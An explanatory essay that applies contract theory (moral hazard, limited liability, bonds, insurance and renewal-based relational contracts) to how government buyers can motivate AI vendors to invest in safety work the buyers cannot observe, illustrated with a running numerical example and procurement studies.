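# How government buyers can give AI vendors a reason to invest in safety they cannot fully observe

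## Why is a vendor's safety effort hard for a government buyer to see?

American public offices get most of their artificial intelligence (AI) through public procurement, the process by which governments buy goods and services from outside suppliers. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 statement by Senator Gary Peters that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. Five of the seven city governments in the study had no capacity to build AI in house. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says that these agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024.

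A government that buys an AI system also buys some amount of safety effort, even if no one mentions it. Safety effort here means work by the vendor that lowers the chance of harmful failures. For example, the vendor can spend two days or two months paying people to try to make the model misbehave. It can guard its servers well or badly. When a late test looks worrying, it can delay the release, or ship on the planned date and fix things afterwards. Safety effort takes engineers' time and computing power, and sometimes loses the vendor sales. A vendor left to itself will probably do less of it than the public would like, because much of the harm from a failure falls on residents and not on the company.

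Governments could regulate AI vendors' safety work, but they can also influence it as customers. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) makes the general case that large buyers shape what their suppliers do. The US military has an annual budget of $916 billion, and companies that want to sell to it, including foreign ones, adapt their products to its purchasing standards. Large private buyers such as Walmart and Apple also shape their suppliers' practices. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes procurement as one of the few ways governments can influence AI vendors in the absence of federal regulation.

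Tomei and colleagues concede that strict procurement standards keep out firms that cannot afford to comply, and they argue that AI still needs generally applicable measures of safety and reliability before such standards can work in practice. One of their model cases is the Apollo programme, where NASA held its contractors to precise reliability and performance criteria. Standards also affect only the purchases that go through the procurement process. The New Orleans police used predictive software from Palantir that the city had received as a gift, so the city's usual checks never started, and council members did not know of the arrangement. City employees can likewise buy cheap AI tools on a purchasing card without competition among vendors or negotiation of terms.

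### What a buyer can check

Some of a vendor's safety work leaves evidence that an outsider can verify. A buyer can confirm that documents such as a test report or an incident response plan exist. It can ask for certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO, which show that an outside assessor has looked at the company's security and management practices. It can also run the system on its own cases, which the White House Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to do before they award a contract and throughout its life.

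A buyer can learn little about the effort itself from any of this. Suppose a vendor hands over a report on 500 attempts to make its chatbot give dangerous advice, all of them unsuccessful. The report looks much the same whether the testers spent weeks looking for weak points or wrote 500 easy questions in an afternoon. Buyers have even more trouble noticing what the vendor never tested. One participant in the city study described buying an AI chatbot service without considering that it might make things up; the risk of inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. The decision to release a model is probably the hardest part to see, because a buyer can't tell from the product whether an engineer objected or whether a launch date outweighed the objection.

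Existing certificates don't cover a model's behaviour or bias. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that agencies use SOC 2 and ISO as rough indicators of good practice because no comparable certificate exists for either. It also found that 21 of the 39 vendor-written accounts it examined gave no performance results.

### Where the gap comes from

The most direct cause is that vendors refuse to share information. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 city employees between December 2023 and June 2024, and many described vendors who cited intellectual property when refusing basic requests, such as requests for accuracy figures by demographic group or for confirmation of whether the vendor would train its models on the city's data. One IT director, given the pseudonym Rebecca, declined to buy from a vendor that called basic information about its model's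 performance "proprietary". She could do so because her city's policy required an AI review. In other cities, reviewers had no such authority, and purchases went ahead even though the vendor had fallen short of the city's standards.

Vendors sometimes have a legitimate reason for secrecy. Under public records laws, competitors may obtain whatever a vendor writes to a city, and vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that this made them cautious about describing their methods. A vendor with excellent safety practices may therefore disclose as little as one with none, so a buyer can't reliably infer poor safety from a lack of disclosure.

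Even if vendors disclosed everything, governments would have too few people who could interpret it. Jennifer, a privacy specialist in the city study, said her department asked vendors for performance statistics but did not know what counted as a good answer. Officials at all five federal agencies that GAO examined reported limited access to technical experts, and staff on a Department of Veterans Affairs project to automate benefits decisions struggled to set criteria for choosing among vendors. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on early warning systems that vendors control, describes a public sector in which purchasers lack the capacity to evaluate systems and vendors cite trade secrets.

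A buyer who watches for serious failures will learn slowly about a vendor's safety effort, because such failures are rare. Suppose a careless vendor's system causes a grave incident once in 50 years on average, and a careful vendor's system does so once in 150. Over a five-year contract, the careless vendor has about a 90% chance of avoiding an incident and the careful one about 97%, so the buyer will usually see no serious incident from either. Smaller errors happen more often, but someone has to count them. The vendor of a gunshot detector gave one city neither performance evaluations nor advice on how to produce them, so the city's staff made up their own metrics.

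What the buyer learns also goes out of date. GAO found that agencies often acquire AI as a continuing service, and commercial developers keep updating their models. A test done before the award may have covered a model the vendor has since replaced. Reliability can also decline over time, which GAO calls model drift. Agencies need a contractual right to retest, and they do not always have one. Under deadline pressure, officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency bought an AI planning tool through an existing contract, then found they could not require the vendor to test it after the award. In the cities, vendors added AI features to software the city was already paying for. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but other city employees found they could not switch off AI features in software they depended on.

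Finally, the company that signs the contract often hasn't built the model. Many public-sector vendors adapt a general-purpose model from a larger developer, and they told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not disclose information that they couldn't access themselves. A March 2026 draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, would have made the contractor answer for every AI provider in its supply chain, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. But the law firm Ward & Berry points out in *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* that prime contractors typically neither see nor control the upstream developer's training data, model architecture or development process. Like the government, the contractor then has to guess how carefully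 its supplier worked.

### Hidden effort and hidden type

Economists have studied similar problems for decades, both in procurement and in contract theory, the study of how payments can motivate people whose work the payer cannot see. The general results below therefore have solid foundations, but applying them to AI vendors' safety effort is an inference that remains largely untested. Recent research on contracts for AI services mostly concerns other kinds of hidden conduct. For example, *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) cites work on incentives when providers bill by the token (a small unit of text) and on whether providers run the models they advertise.

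The theory distinguishes between a vendor's actions and its type, either of which may be hidden from the buyer. Moral hazard is the temptation to save on effort that the other party pays for but cannot observe. Adverse selection arises when the buyer cannot tell what kind of vendor it is facing, for instance whether the vendor's managers care about safety at all. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) makes the same distinction between hidden actions and hidden type for clients who hire AI agents. Both problems can occur in a single company. A vendor may have a sincere safety team and still cut its testing short in a quarter when money is tight.

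Adverse selection and moral hazard need different remedies. A buyer facing adverse selection needs ways to tell vendors apart before or during the contract. Reducing moral hazard means making safety effort worthwhile for the vendor, and even perfect knowledge of the vendor's character wouldn't do that.

Moral hazard is hard to handle because results usually don't reveal effort. Under this condition, called imperfect monitoring, a buyer sometimes sees bad signals despite effort and good signals without it. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a small example. A contractor can do nothing, which costs it nothing and produces a result worth 0 to the buyer. A moderate effort costs the contractor 1 and produces a result worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A high effort costs it 2 and produces a result worth 7 with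 probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. A buyer who receives the result worth 1 cannot tell whether the contractor made only a moderate effort or made a high effort and had bad luck.

The best contract for this buyer pays 3 for the good result and nothing otherwise. High effort costs the contractor 1 more than moderate effort and raises the chance of the good result by one third, so the payment must be at least 3 to cover the extra cost. The contractor expects to receive 2.5 (five sixths of 3) for work that costs 2. The remaining 0.5 is a rent, meaning profit above what the contractor needs to take the job.

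The buyer could take that half back if it could charge the contractor 0.5 whatever happened, since the gap between the payments for good and bad results would stay at 3. But the contractor would then owe money after a bad result, and Dütting and colleagues rule out negative payments. This restriction is called limited liability. It caps what a vendor can be made to lose, and it may come from the law, the contract or the size of the vendor's assets. A startup with $5 million in the bank cannot pay $50 million in damages, whatever it has signed. Because of the cap, the buyer has to motivate the vendor partly with the prospect of gain, which leaves the vendor with a rent. The rent is an expense for the buyer, but it also gives the vendor something to lose.

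### The running example

The rest of the analysis uses one example with invented numbers. One vendor sells an AI system to one government buyer every year. Safety effort costs the vendor 2 a year (all amounts are in millions of dollars). At the end of each year, the buyer sees one signal, either good or bad. A bad signal might be an incident or a failed audit, and its probability is 5% if the vendor made the effort and 15% if it did not. The vendor has no other costs, so it keeps the whole price if it skips the effort and the price minus 2 if it doesn't.

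A bad signal is three times as likely when a vendor neglects safety as when it makes the effort. Suppose the buyer starts out thinking effort and neglect equally likely. After one bad signal, it should put the chance of neglect at 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the vendor did the work. After one good signal, the chance of neglect falls only from 50% to about 47%. Even over five years, about 23% of careful vendors collect at least one bad signal, and about 44% of careless ones collect none.

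The example uses a discount factor of 0.9, which means that a dollar of next year's profit is worth 90 cents today. It is worth less partly because the vendor would rather have the money sooner, for example to earn interest on it, and partly because the relationship might end before then for reasons unrelated to safety. If a guaranteed dollar next year is worth 95 cents today and the programme has a 95% chance of surviving the year, the discount factor is 0.95 × 0.95, or roughly 0.9. At that rate, a profit of 1 every year, starting today and continuing for as long as the relationship lasts, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today.

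Now consider the vendor's choice in one particular year. Skipping the effort saves 2 for certain and raises the chance of a bad signal by 10 percentage points. Write L for whatever the vendor loses when a bad signal arrives, measured in money at the time of the choice. The vendor earns at least as much by making the effort as by skipping it only if

0.10 × L ≥ 2, that is, L ≥ 20.

This is the vendor's incentive constraint. If the buyer could observe effort directly, a threatened loss of 2 would be enough, but with signals this noisy, the threatened loss has to be 20. Even a careful vendor draws a bad signal one year in twenty, so it should expect to lose 1 a year to false alarms, half of what the effort costs.

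## Why not write safety into the contract and pay for it?

The vendor in the running example makes the effort only if a bad signal costs it at least 20. The buyer could try to create that loss by contract. If the two sides deal with each other for only one year, the vendor has no renewal to lose, so the contract must set a penalty F of at least 20, which the vendor pays if the year's signal is bad.

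With a penalty of 20, a careful vendor spends 2 on effort and expects to lose 1 to false alarms, so it needs a price of at least 3. The buyer pays 3 and gets 1 back on average, which leaves a net payment of 2, the same as the cost of the effort. The noise in the signal therefore costs the buyer nothing on average. Harris and Raviv (1979) concluded more generally that closer monitoring brings no gain if the party doing the work is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average profit. But one year in twenty, a careful vendor is penalized anyway and loses 19.

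If the vendor can't pay such a penalty, the buyer can offer a bonus after a good signal and nothing after a bad one. Effort costs the vendor 2 and raises the chance of a good signal from 85% to 95%, so the bonus must also be 20. A careful vendor collects it in 19 years out of 20, so the buyer pays 19 on average and the vendor keeps a rent of 17 after the cost of effort. The rent is this large because a vendor that did nothing would also expect 17 (85% of 20), and the buyer has to make effort at least as attractive.

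Many contracts lie between these extremes. Suppose the vendor can pay 5 after a bad signal. The buyer then needs to pay only 15 after a good one, which brings the average payment down to 14 and the rent to 12. Each million that the vendor can lose saves the buyer a million in rent. This trade-off between incentives and rents is standard theory, and *Moral Hazard* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2016) includes it among the main trade-offs it surveys.

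### Vendors that cannot pay

A penalty deters a company only up to what the company can lose. Shavell (1986) worked out the consequences for accident law in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and may then spend too little on running it safely, because it can lose only the $100 million.

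If the vendor in the running example has assets of 10, it can lose no more than that, whether the contract names a penalty of 20 or 2,000. Effort then reduces its expected loss by 1 and costs 2, so it skips the effort. It would still skip the effort if a failure would cost residents 500, which would make the effort worth 50 to them. A liability cap in the contract has the same effect. If the cap is the year's price of 3, effort saves the vendor only 0.3. A large AI developer could easily pay $20 million, but it would probably insist on a cap before risking several times the contract's value.

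Shavell also considers making other companies liable alongside the one that caused the harm. He expects this to reduce risk to the extent that the others have assets at stake and can control what that company does. For AI, an obvious candidate is the developer whose model the vendor adapts. The GSA's draft clause would instead have made the contractor answer for the developer.

The penalty can be smaller if it falls only on careless vendors. Suppose an investigator could establish, after a bad signal, whether the vendor had made the effort. Only a careless vendor would then pay the penalty F, with probability 15%, so the buyer would need 0.15 × F ≥ 2, or a penalty of at least about 13.3. This resembles the legal rule of negligence, under which an injurer pays only if it took too little care. Under strict liability, where injurers pay for any harm they cause, those with too few assets take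 too little care. Shavell shows that some of them would take proper care under negligence. But someone has to reconstruct the vendor's effort after the event, which is difficult. A buyer can make this easier by requiring the vendor to keep records of its tests and of internal objections to a release, and to disclose them after an incident.

### Bonds, withheld payments and insurance

A buyer can secure part of the money in advance. If it withholds the price of 3 until the signal arrives, the vendor has 3 at stake and the buyer doesn't need to sue for it. But withholding can't put more than the price at stake. To reach 20, the vendor would also have to post a bond of 17, a deposit it gets back only after a good signal. If the bond earns no interest and a guaranteed dollar next year is worth 95 cents today, tying up 17 for a year costs the vendor about 0.85. The vendor will want to recover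 this through the price, so the buyer pays roughly 2.85 for the effort, far less than 19.

Few small vendors could raise $17 million to win a $3 million contract. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) studies a related policy, which requires people to own a minimum amount before taking part in a risky activity. It finds that the best minimum is lower than the full harm they might cause, because the requirement keeps out some people whose activity would do more good than harm. Bonds also give the buyer a reason to call a signal bad, since the buyer then keeps the money. The vendor will therefore sensibly demand a signal that an outsider can confirm, which rules out much of what the buyer learns informally.

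Insurance can turn a large, rare loss into small, regular payments. Suppose the buyer requires the vendor to insure against the penalty of 20, and the insurer can see the vendor's effort and charges a premium equal to the expected claim. A careful vendor then pays 1 a year and a careless one pays 3, so being careful saves 2, exactly the cost of the effort. Even a company with few assets can pay these premiums. The buyer has to make the insurance compulsory, because such a company would be paying mostly to cover losses it would otherwise never bear.

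If the insurer can't see the effort, the result reverses. Every vendor then pays the same premium, the insurer pays the penalty, and the vendor gains nothing by being careful. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance may then do worse than a minimum asset requirement. His earlier paper suggests that insurers can cheaply check whether a utility has installed a safety device but may be unable to tell how well it trains its operators. An AI insurer could similarly confirm that a vendor restricts access to its servers, but it would have about as much trouble as the government in judging whether the vendor's testers had really tried to break the model.

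### When failures are rare

Paying for good outcomes becomes more expensive as failures become rarer. Suppose a careful vendor has probability p of a bad signal and a careless one has three times that, as in the running example. The gap between them is 2p, so the penalty or bonus must be 2/(2p) = 1/p. That is 20 when p is 5%, as before, and 150 for the grave incidents that a careful vendor causes once in 150 years.

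A buyer that could impose any penalty wouldn't mind, because the careful vendor would still expect to lose only 1 a year. A buyer that had to use a bonus would pay 149 on average for effort that costs 2. It would pay nearly all of that in years when a careless vendor would also have had a clean record.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a similar result for people who check an AI system's output. The AI makes a mistake with probability p, and the worker may catch it through effort the employer can't observe. Suppose careful checking costs the worker $1 and catches every mistake, and the AI is wrong once in 100 tasks. Checking then raises the chance of a correct answer by only one percentage point, so the employer must pay $100 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile. If the AI improves to one mistake in 1,000, the employer must pay $1,000. In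 general, if pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers and the worker is risk-neutral, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p.

For other pay schemes based on accuracy, Yin and colleagues prove only a weaker bound. With a risk-neutral worker, this bound grows with the logarithm of 1/p, far more slowly but still without limit. Cleverer schemes might therefore be cheaper when the employer scores many tasks. A buyer with a single good-or-bad signal cannot use them, because it can only choose one payment for each result.

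The theorems don't apply directly to AI vendors. The worker in the model takes the AI's error rate as given, whereas a vendor's safety effort changes how often its own system fails. The model also rules out negative payments, so its results cover buyers who cannot impose penalties. The reason for the expense still carries over to vendors. If failures would be rare even without the effort, good outcomes are weak evidence of it. This could become a bigger problem as the underlying AI models improve, because a vendor adapting an already reliable model has less visible effect on the number of failures.

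Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes as a remedy. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer in, say, one task in ten and pays the worker $10 for correcting each one. The worker then expects to earn $1 per task by checking, however accurate the AI is otherwise. A government could similarly test a vendor's system on difficult cases the vendor hasn't seen. If a careful vendor passed 90% of the time and a careless one 40%, a bonus of 4 would be enough, and the rent would fall from 17 to 1.6. These numbers assume that the work needed to pass the test also prevents real failures.

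### Which signals to use

A buyer with test scores, audits and incident reports also has to decide which of them should affect payment. The classic answer is the informativeness principle, from Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). When payment already depends on one result, adding a second signal can make both sides better off if and only if it carries information about effort that the first result does not. Even a very noisy signal can meet this condition, provided that it costs nothing to collect and use.

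His proof assumes that the person doing the work dislikes risk. The contract must expose that person to some risk to motivate effort, and an extra signal helps match the risk to the effort. One of his examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. If the owner can find out which component failed, the repairman should receive more when the failure was outside his control. By the same reasoning, an AI vendor should lose less after an incident that began with a power cut at the agency than after one that began with a flaw in the model.

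The principle doesn't establish how much a signal is worth. A signal that costs more to collect than it saves doesn't belong in the contract, and *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design* (Dye and Sridharan, 2005) describes a setting where informativeness alone doesn't settle whether to use a signal. Holmstrom mentions saving money by investigating only after bad results or at random. For a government with few technical experts, a full inquiry after each serious incident may be more affordable than constant supervision.

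### What the contract leaves out

So far the buyer has known what effort it wanted. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) studies services whose quality the government cannot fully describe in advance. In the model, both sides can see the quality but neither can prove it to a court, so the problem differs from hidden effort. The contractor can look for ways to improve quality and for ways to cut costs. Cutting costs also lowers quality, but the contract is too vague to forbid it.

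A private contractor keeps everything it saves and bears none of the damage to quality, so it cuts costs too much. It also improves quality too little, because it has to negotiate with the government for extra payment and receives only half of the gain. A public employee needs permission for either kind of change, and so makes fewer harmful cuts but usually has even less reason to improve quality. Public provision is therefore attractive when cost cutting does a lot of damage and there is little room for improvement.

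Hart and colleagues apply their argument mainly to prisons. The American Correctional Association publishes 463 standards for adult prisons, and its food standards even cover calorie intake and the time between meals. But the mandatory standard on the use of force mostly repeats general principles such as self-defence and last resort, and the standards include little about the quality of guards. At a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, the operator ESMOR hired former warehouse guards, which its contract allowed. It also broke the contract's training requirements, and when a riot began in June 1995, the guards ran away. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence on whether private prisons are worse, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

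They are more optimistic about weapons, because the government can write precise performance requirements and private firms have stronger reasons to innovate. AI systems seem to share features with both cases. A contract can require a given accuracy on an agreed set of cases, but it can hardly specify how imaginative the testers must be or how serious an engineer's doubts must be before the company delays a release. The model's alternative, in which the government does the work itself, is also unavailable to many buyers, including most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied.

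### What minimum standards can do

Minimum standards work best for safety work that a buyer can check. Suppose half of the vendor's safety effort is verifiable, such as access controls, an outside security assessment and a tested shutdown plan. This half costs 1 and lowers the probability of a bad signal from 15% to 10%. The buyer can require it, inspect it and pay 1 for it. If inspection always detects missing work, the buyer can enforce the standard by withholding that payment, without a large penalty and without leaving the vendor any rent. The standard also binds a company with few assets, which is why Shavell counts direct safety regulation among the remedies for judgment-proof injurers.

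Standards can be useful even when they only require a vendor to write down its own rules. Many of the prison standards ask for a written policy without saying what the policy should contain. Hart and colleagues point out that a written policy presumably helps to train staff and gives inmates something to cite when they complain or sue. A written test plan could similarly give an AI buyer something to compare with the vendor's records after an incident.

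The other half of the effort, which the buyer can't check, also costs the vendor 1 and lowers the probability of a bad signal from 10% to 5%. To motivate that half, the buyer still has to threaten the vendor with a loss of 1/0.05 = 20.

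## How can the prospect of renewal make a vendor invest in safety?

A vendor that earns a profit every year and expects the buyer to keep coming back loses that future profit if the buyer goes elsewhere. Because this loss doesn't require the vendor to pay anyone, even a startup with no money in the bank can suffer it. Limited liability therefore matters much less here than it does for penalties.

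Economists call such an arrangement a relational contract, an understanding that no court enforces but that both sides keep because they value future business. Malcomson (2010) surveys the theory in *Relational Incentive Contracts* and describes a case from Asanuma's (1989) research on large Japanese car and electrical goods manufacturers. Their basic contracts with suppliers typically ran for one year and then renewed unless either side objected. A manufacturer rarely switched suppliers during the life of a product model, so suppliers mostly competed when the model changed.

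### The renewal condition

Suppose the buyer in the running example renews the contract after every good signal and permanently drops the vendor after a bad one. The vendor's annual margin before the cost of safety effort, π, equals the price in this example. As before, effort costs c = 2, the discount factor is δ = 0.9, and the probability of a bad signal is α = 5% with effort and β = 15% without it.

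Let V be the value of holding the contract to a vendor that always makes the effort. The vendor earns π − c this year. With probability 1 − α the signal is good, and next year the vendor is in the same position again, which is worth δV today. So

V = (π − c) + δ(1 − α)V, which gives V = (π − c) / (1 − δ(1 − α)).

Now suppose the vendor considers skipping the effort for one year. It saves c, but its chance of losing the contract rises by β − α, and the loss is worth δV today. Effort therefore pays if

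δ(β − α)V ≥ c.

A vendor that can't gain by skipping one year can't gain by skipping several either, because it faces the same choice every year.

In the example, V is (π − 2)/0.145 and the condition is 0.09 × V ≥ 2, so V must be at least 22.2. In today's money that is 0.9 × 22.2 = 20, the same loss that a penalty would have to impose. The margin π must therefore be at least 2 + 0.145 × 22.2, or about 5.2. At that margin, the vendor keeps a rent of 3.2 a year, compared with 17 under a one-year bonus.

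Renewal is cheaper because the same future profits give the vendor a reason to invest in safety year after year. A one-year bonus has to supply the whole 20 every year. Under the renewal rule, the vendor risks losing the profits of all future years at once, and if it keeps its contract, it has just as much to lose the next year.

The smallest rent that works can be split into two terms:

c(1 − δ) / (δ(β − α)) + cα / (β − α) = 2.2 + 1.0.

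The 2.2 is there because the vendor gets its reward later and discounts it, and the 1.0 makes up for false alarms. In Malcomson's basic model, the buyer checks quality with some probability and never mistakes a careful supplier for a careless one. A 10% chance of detection would again require a loss of 20, but with no false alarms, a rent of 2.2 would be enough.

The necessary margin depends heavily on how much the vendor values the future. It is 4.1 at a discount factor of 0.95, 8 at 0.8 and 23 at 0.5. A startup that may run out of cash within months is hard to motivate with renewal, as is any vendor that expects the programme to be cancelled. Incentives also remain expensive when failures are rare. If the only signal is a grave incident that a careful vendor causes once in 150 years, the rent must be about 17.7 a year, which is still far below the 147 that a one-year bonus would leave the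 vendor.

The condition also assumes that a vendor that loses the contract earns nothing in its place. Malcomson subtracts whatever the supplier could earn elsewhere. If an AI company can move the same engineers and computing power to another customer at the same profit, losing the government contract costs it nothing. Commercial demand can therefore weaken the threat of non-renewal even when the government pays well.

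Malcomson describes an experiment by Brown and colleagues (2004) that supports the basic mechanism. Participants acted as buyers and suppliers. When nobody enforced their agreements, repeated dealings led to much higher performance than single encounters, though still below the level under enforceable contracts. Buyers' freedom to end a relationship was important to this result. The sessions lasted only a few hours, so they can't show how a company behaves over several years.

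### Dropping a vendor that did nothing wrong

At a margin of 5.2 or more, the vendor makes the effort every year. A buyer who understands this knows that every bad signal is a false alarm, but still has to drop the vendor, because a vendor that expected forgiveness would have no reason to make the effort. The next bad signal might well then be accurate.

Green and Porter (1984) found the same pattern in a model of cartels. The members agree to restrict output to keep the price high, but each sees only the market price, so they cannot tell whether a low price is due to cheating or weak demand. When the price falls low enough, they start a temporary price war. In equilibrium nobody cheats, yet price wars still break out when demand is weak, and without them the members would start cheating.

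In the running example, a careful vendor loses the contract to a false alarm once in 20 years on average. Replacing the vendor also hurts the buyer if it has to retrain staff, move data and test a new system. The buyer can be more lenient when the margin is higher. Suppose it drops the vendor with probability φ after a bad signal and otherwise renews. Then V = (π − c) / (1 − δ(1 − αφ)), and effort pays if δ(β − α)φV ≥ c. At a margin of 8, this requires φ ≥ 0.44, so the buyer can forgive more than half of all bad signals, and a careful vendor loses the contract only once in 45 years on average. An agency wouldn't decide renewals by lottery, but a review whose outcome the vendor can't predict would have much the same effect.

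Leniency is a poor reason to raise the price, though. Raising the margin from 5.2 to 8 costs the buyer about 2.8 a year and prevents one mistaken dismissal every 36 years, so it is worthwhile only if each mistaken dismissal costs the buyer more than 100. If the margin is already 8 for some other reason, the buyer can be lenient at no extra cost.

A buyer can also reduce errors by judging a longer record, because luck tends to average out over time while the effects of neglect add up. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, traces this idea to Radner (1985), who studied "review strategies", in which the principal collects results over several periods and punishes the agent only if the record as a whole is poor.

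Over five signals, a buyer with a one-strike rule drops 23% of careful vendors and 56% of careless ones, while a buyer with a two-strike rule drops 2.3% and 16%. The one-strike rule removes more careless vendors, but a careless vendor is two and a half times as likely to be dropped as a careful one under that rule, compared with seven times under the two-strike rule.

Whether this helps depends on how long the record takes to build up. If all five signals arrive within a year and the vendor sets its effort once, at the start, the necessary rent is about 2.0 under the one-strike rule and 1.9 under the two-strike rule, so leniency does not raise the rent. The buyer also wrongly drops a careful vendor only once every 44 years under the two-strike rule, compared with every four or five years under the one-strike rule.

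If the buyer gets only one signal a year, a five-year review works badly. A vendor with four good years knows it will keep the contract even if the fifth signal is bad, so it can skip the safety work that year. Even in the first year, the vendor is five years away from losing the contract. Radner's reviews come close to the best possible outcome only when both sides discount the future very little. An AI buyer would therefore do better to judge many test results from one year than to wait for five annual reports.

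### The price of good behaviour

The rent comes from a price above cost. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that a high price can substitute for an enforceable promise. A firm will keep its word only if the price is far enough above the costs it could recover by leaving the market that cheating would lose it more in future rents than it gained. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) similarly argued that a wage above the going rate gives workers a reason not to slack.

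This rent can persist even when new firms are free to enter and compete for it. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) explains why, for markets where buyers can't judge quality before they purchase. The premium on high-quality goods deters sellers from cutting quality for a quick profit before buyers notice. It also repays sellers' earlier investment in their reputation, so a firm can earn the premium every year without making an unusual profit over its whole life.

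The contract in the running example is worth 22.2 to a vendor that wins it at the minimum margin. Vendors would accept large initial losses to win it, perhaps by offering free pilots. If they had enough money, competition could drive them to give up the whole 22.2 at the start. Net of the first year's price, the winner would pay the buyer about 17, which equals the bond the buyer needed in the one-year case. Few small vendors can afford that, so the buyer usually recovers only part of the rent. It recovers nothing if vendors compete for the contract by lobbying.

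Meijer, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2021) studied a similar problem in *Contingent Penalty and Contingent Renewal Supply Contracts in High-Tech Industry*, after discussions with ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for chip production. A supplier must build capacity before anyone knows how many parts the manufacturer will need. The manufacturer can inspect the supplier's equipment, but it can't verify capacity because the supplier may assign its technicians to other customers. It learns that capacity is too low only when the supplier fails to deliver. By then, a missing part that costs a few hundred euros may be holding up a machine worth millions.

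The supplier builds too little capacity because it earns too little from each part. Suppose that, after production costs, a delivered part brings in 100 times the cost of the capacity to make it, but the supplier receives only twice that cost. In the model, capacity should then cover firm orders plus 4.6 times the average uncertain demand, but the supplier builds only enough to cover firm orders plus 0.7 times that average.

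A penalty for shortfalls would solve the problem and give the manufacturer all of the profit, but the necessary penalty may be too high to enforce. Meijer and colleagues therefore propose a contingent renewal contract, under which the supplier gets the next product generation only if it met the demand for the current one. This contract can lead the supplier to build as much capacity as it would under the penalty. But the manufacturer can't take all of the profit, because the threat of losing the next generation works only if the supplier would profit from it. The manufacturer can still get most of the profit if its selling price far exceeds the supplier's costs and either the supplier values the future highly or customers place many of their orders in advance.

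Even a supplier with ample capacity can lose the contract when demand is unusually high, much as a careful AI vendor can have an incident. A shortage is easy to recognise, but a government and its vendor may disagree about whether an incident was the vendor's fault.

### When a promised bonus is believable

The buyer can lower the necessary margin further by withholding the year's payment until it has seen the signal. Suppose it pays 4.7 after a good signal, and after a bad one pays nothing and drops the vendor. A bad signal then costs the vendor this year's payment and the future contracts, together worth 20. The buyer pays about 4.5 a year on average, compared with the 5.2 it would have to pay if it relied on renewal alone.

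If a court can verify the signal, the buyer can write this into the contract. Otherwise the vendor has to trust the buyer, who saves 4.7 by calling a good year bad. In Malcomson's model, a buyer keeps its promise only if it would lose at least the value of the bonus by ending the relationship. An agency that would lose nothing by replacing the system therefore can't credibly promise any bonus.

Levin (2003) turned this into a general limit. The gap between the highest and lowest payments the parties leave to each other's discretion can't exceed today's value of their joint gain from staying together. At a discount factor of 0.9, a joint gain of 1 a year starting next year is worth 9 today. If the parties relied on discretionary payments for the whole gap of 20, their joint gain would have to be at least 2.2 a year. Better bookkeeping or more promises wouldn't relax this limit.

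In the basic model, only the joint gain from renewal matters, not how the parties share it. A vendor with a lot to lose needs little further incentive, and if the buyer has a lot to lose, it can credibly promise a large bonus. But the parties share the gain through fixed payments, which may have to go from the vendor to the buyer, and a vendor without assets can't make them.

*Relational Contracts and Competitive Screening* (Calzolari and Spagnolo, 2009) shows that keeping equally good vendors in reserve makes a buyer's threat of dismissal believable, but also means that vendors can't trust any promise of a bonus, because the buyer can refuse to pay and replace the angry vendor without losing anything. This result assumes that the other vendors don't learn who broke the agreement. A government whose payment decisions are public would find it harder to cheat one vendor after another.

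One advantage of dismissal over bonds and withheld payments is that a buyer gains nothing by replacing a vendor with an equally good one, so it has no reason to misreport what it saw. Calzolari and Spagnolo argue that their results would therefore hold even if the buyer's judgement of quality were subjective, as much of a government's judgement of safety effort will be.

### What price competition does to the rent

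The vendor needs a margin of 5.2, and ordinary price competition tends to eliminate it. Suppose several identical vendors bid for each year's contract and the lowest price wins. Vendors that intend to make the effort will bid the price down to 2. A vendor that intends to skip it can bid even lower because it has no costs to cover, so the vendor that plans to do the least wins.

Calzolari and Spagnolo analyse this conflict. In their model, a buyer purchases repeatedly, each time from one of several vendors. It doesn't know the vendors' costs, which change between purchases, so it holds auctions to help it find the cheapest vendor. The buyer can see the quality it receives but can't prove it in court, so it enforces quality by threatening to exclude a vendor from later auctions. Adding bidders weakens this threat, because each vendor wins less often and earns less when it wins.

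The table below uses invented numbers to show how fast this happens. Each vendor's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range 10 wide, and the winner's profit is the gap between its own cost and the next lowest cost. Future auctions take place once a year, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Bidders | Chance of winning | Average profit when winning | Value today of all future auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
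| 2 | 50% | 3.3 | 15 |
| 3 | 33% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 20% | 1.7 | 3 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

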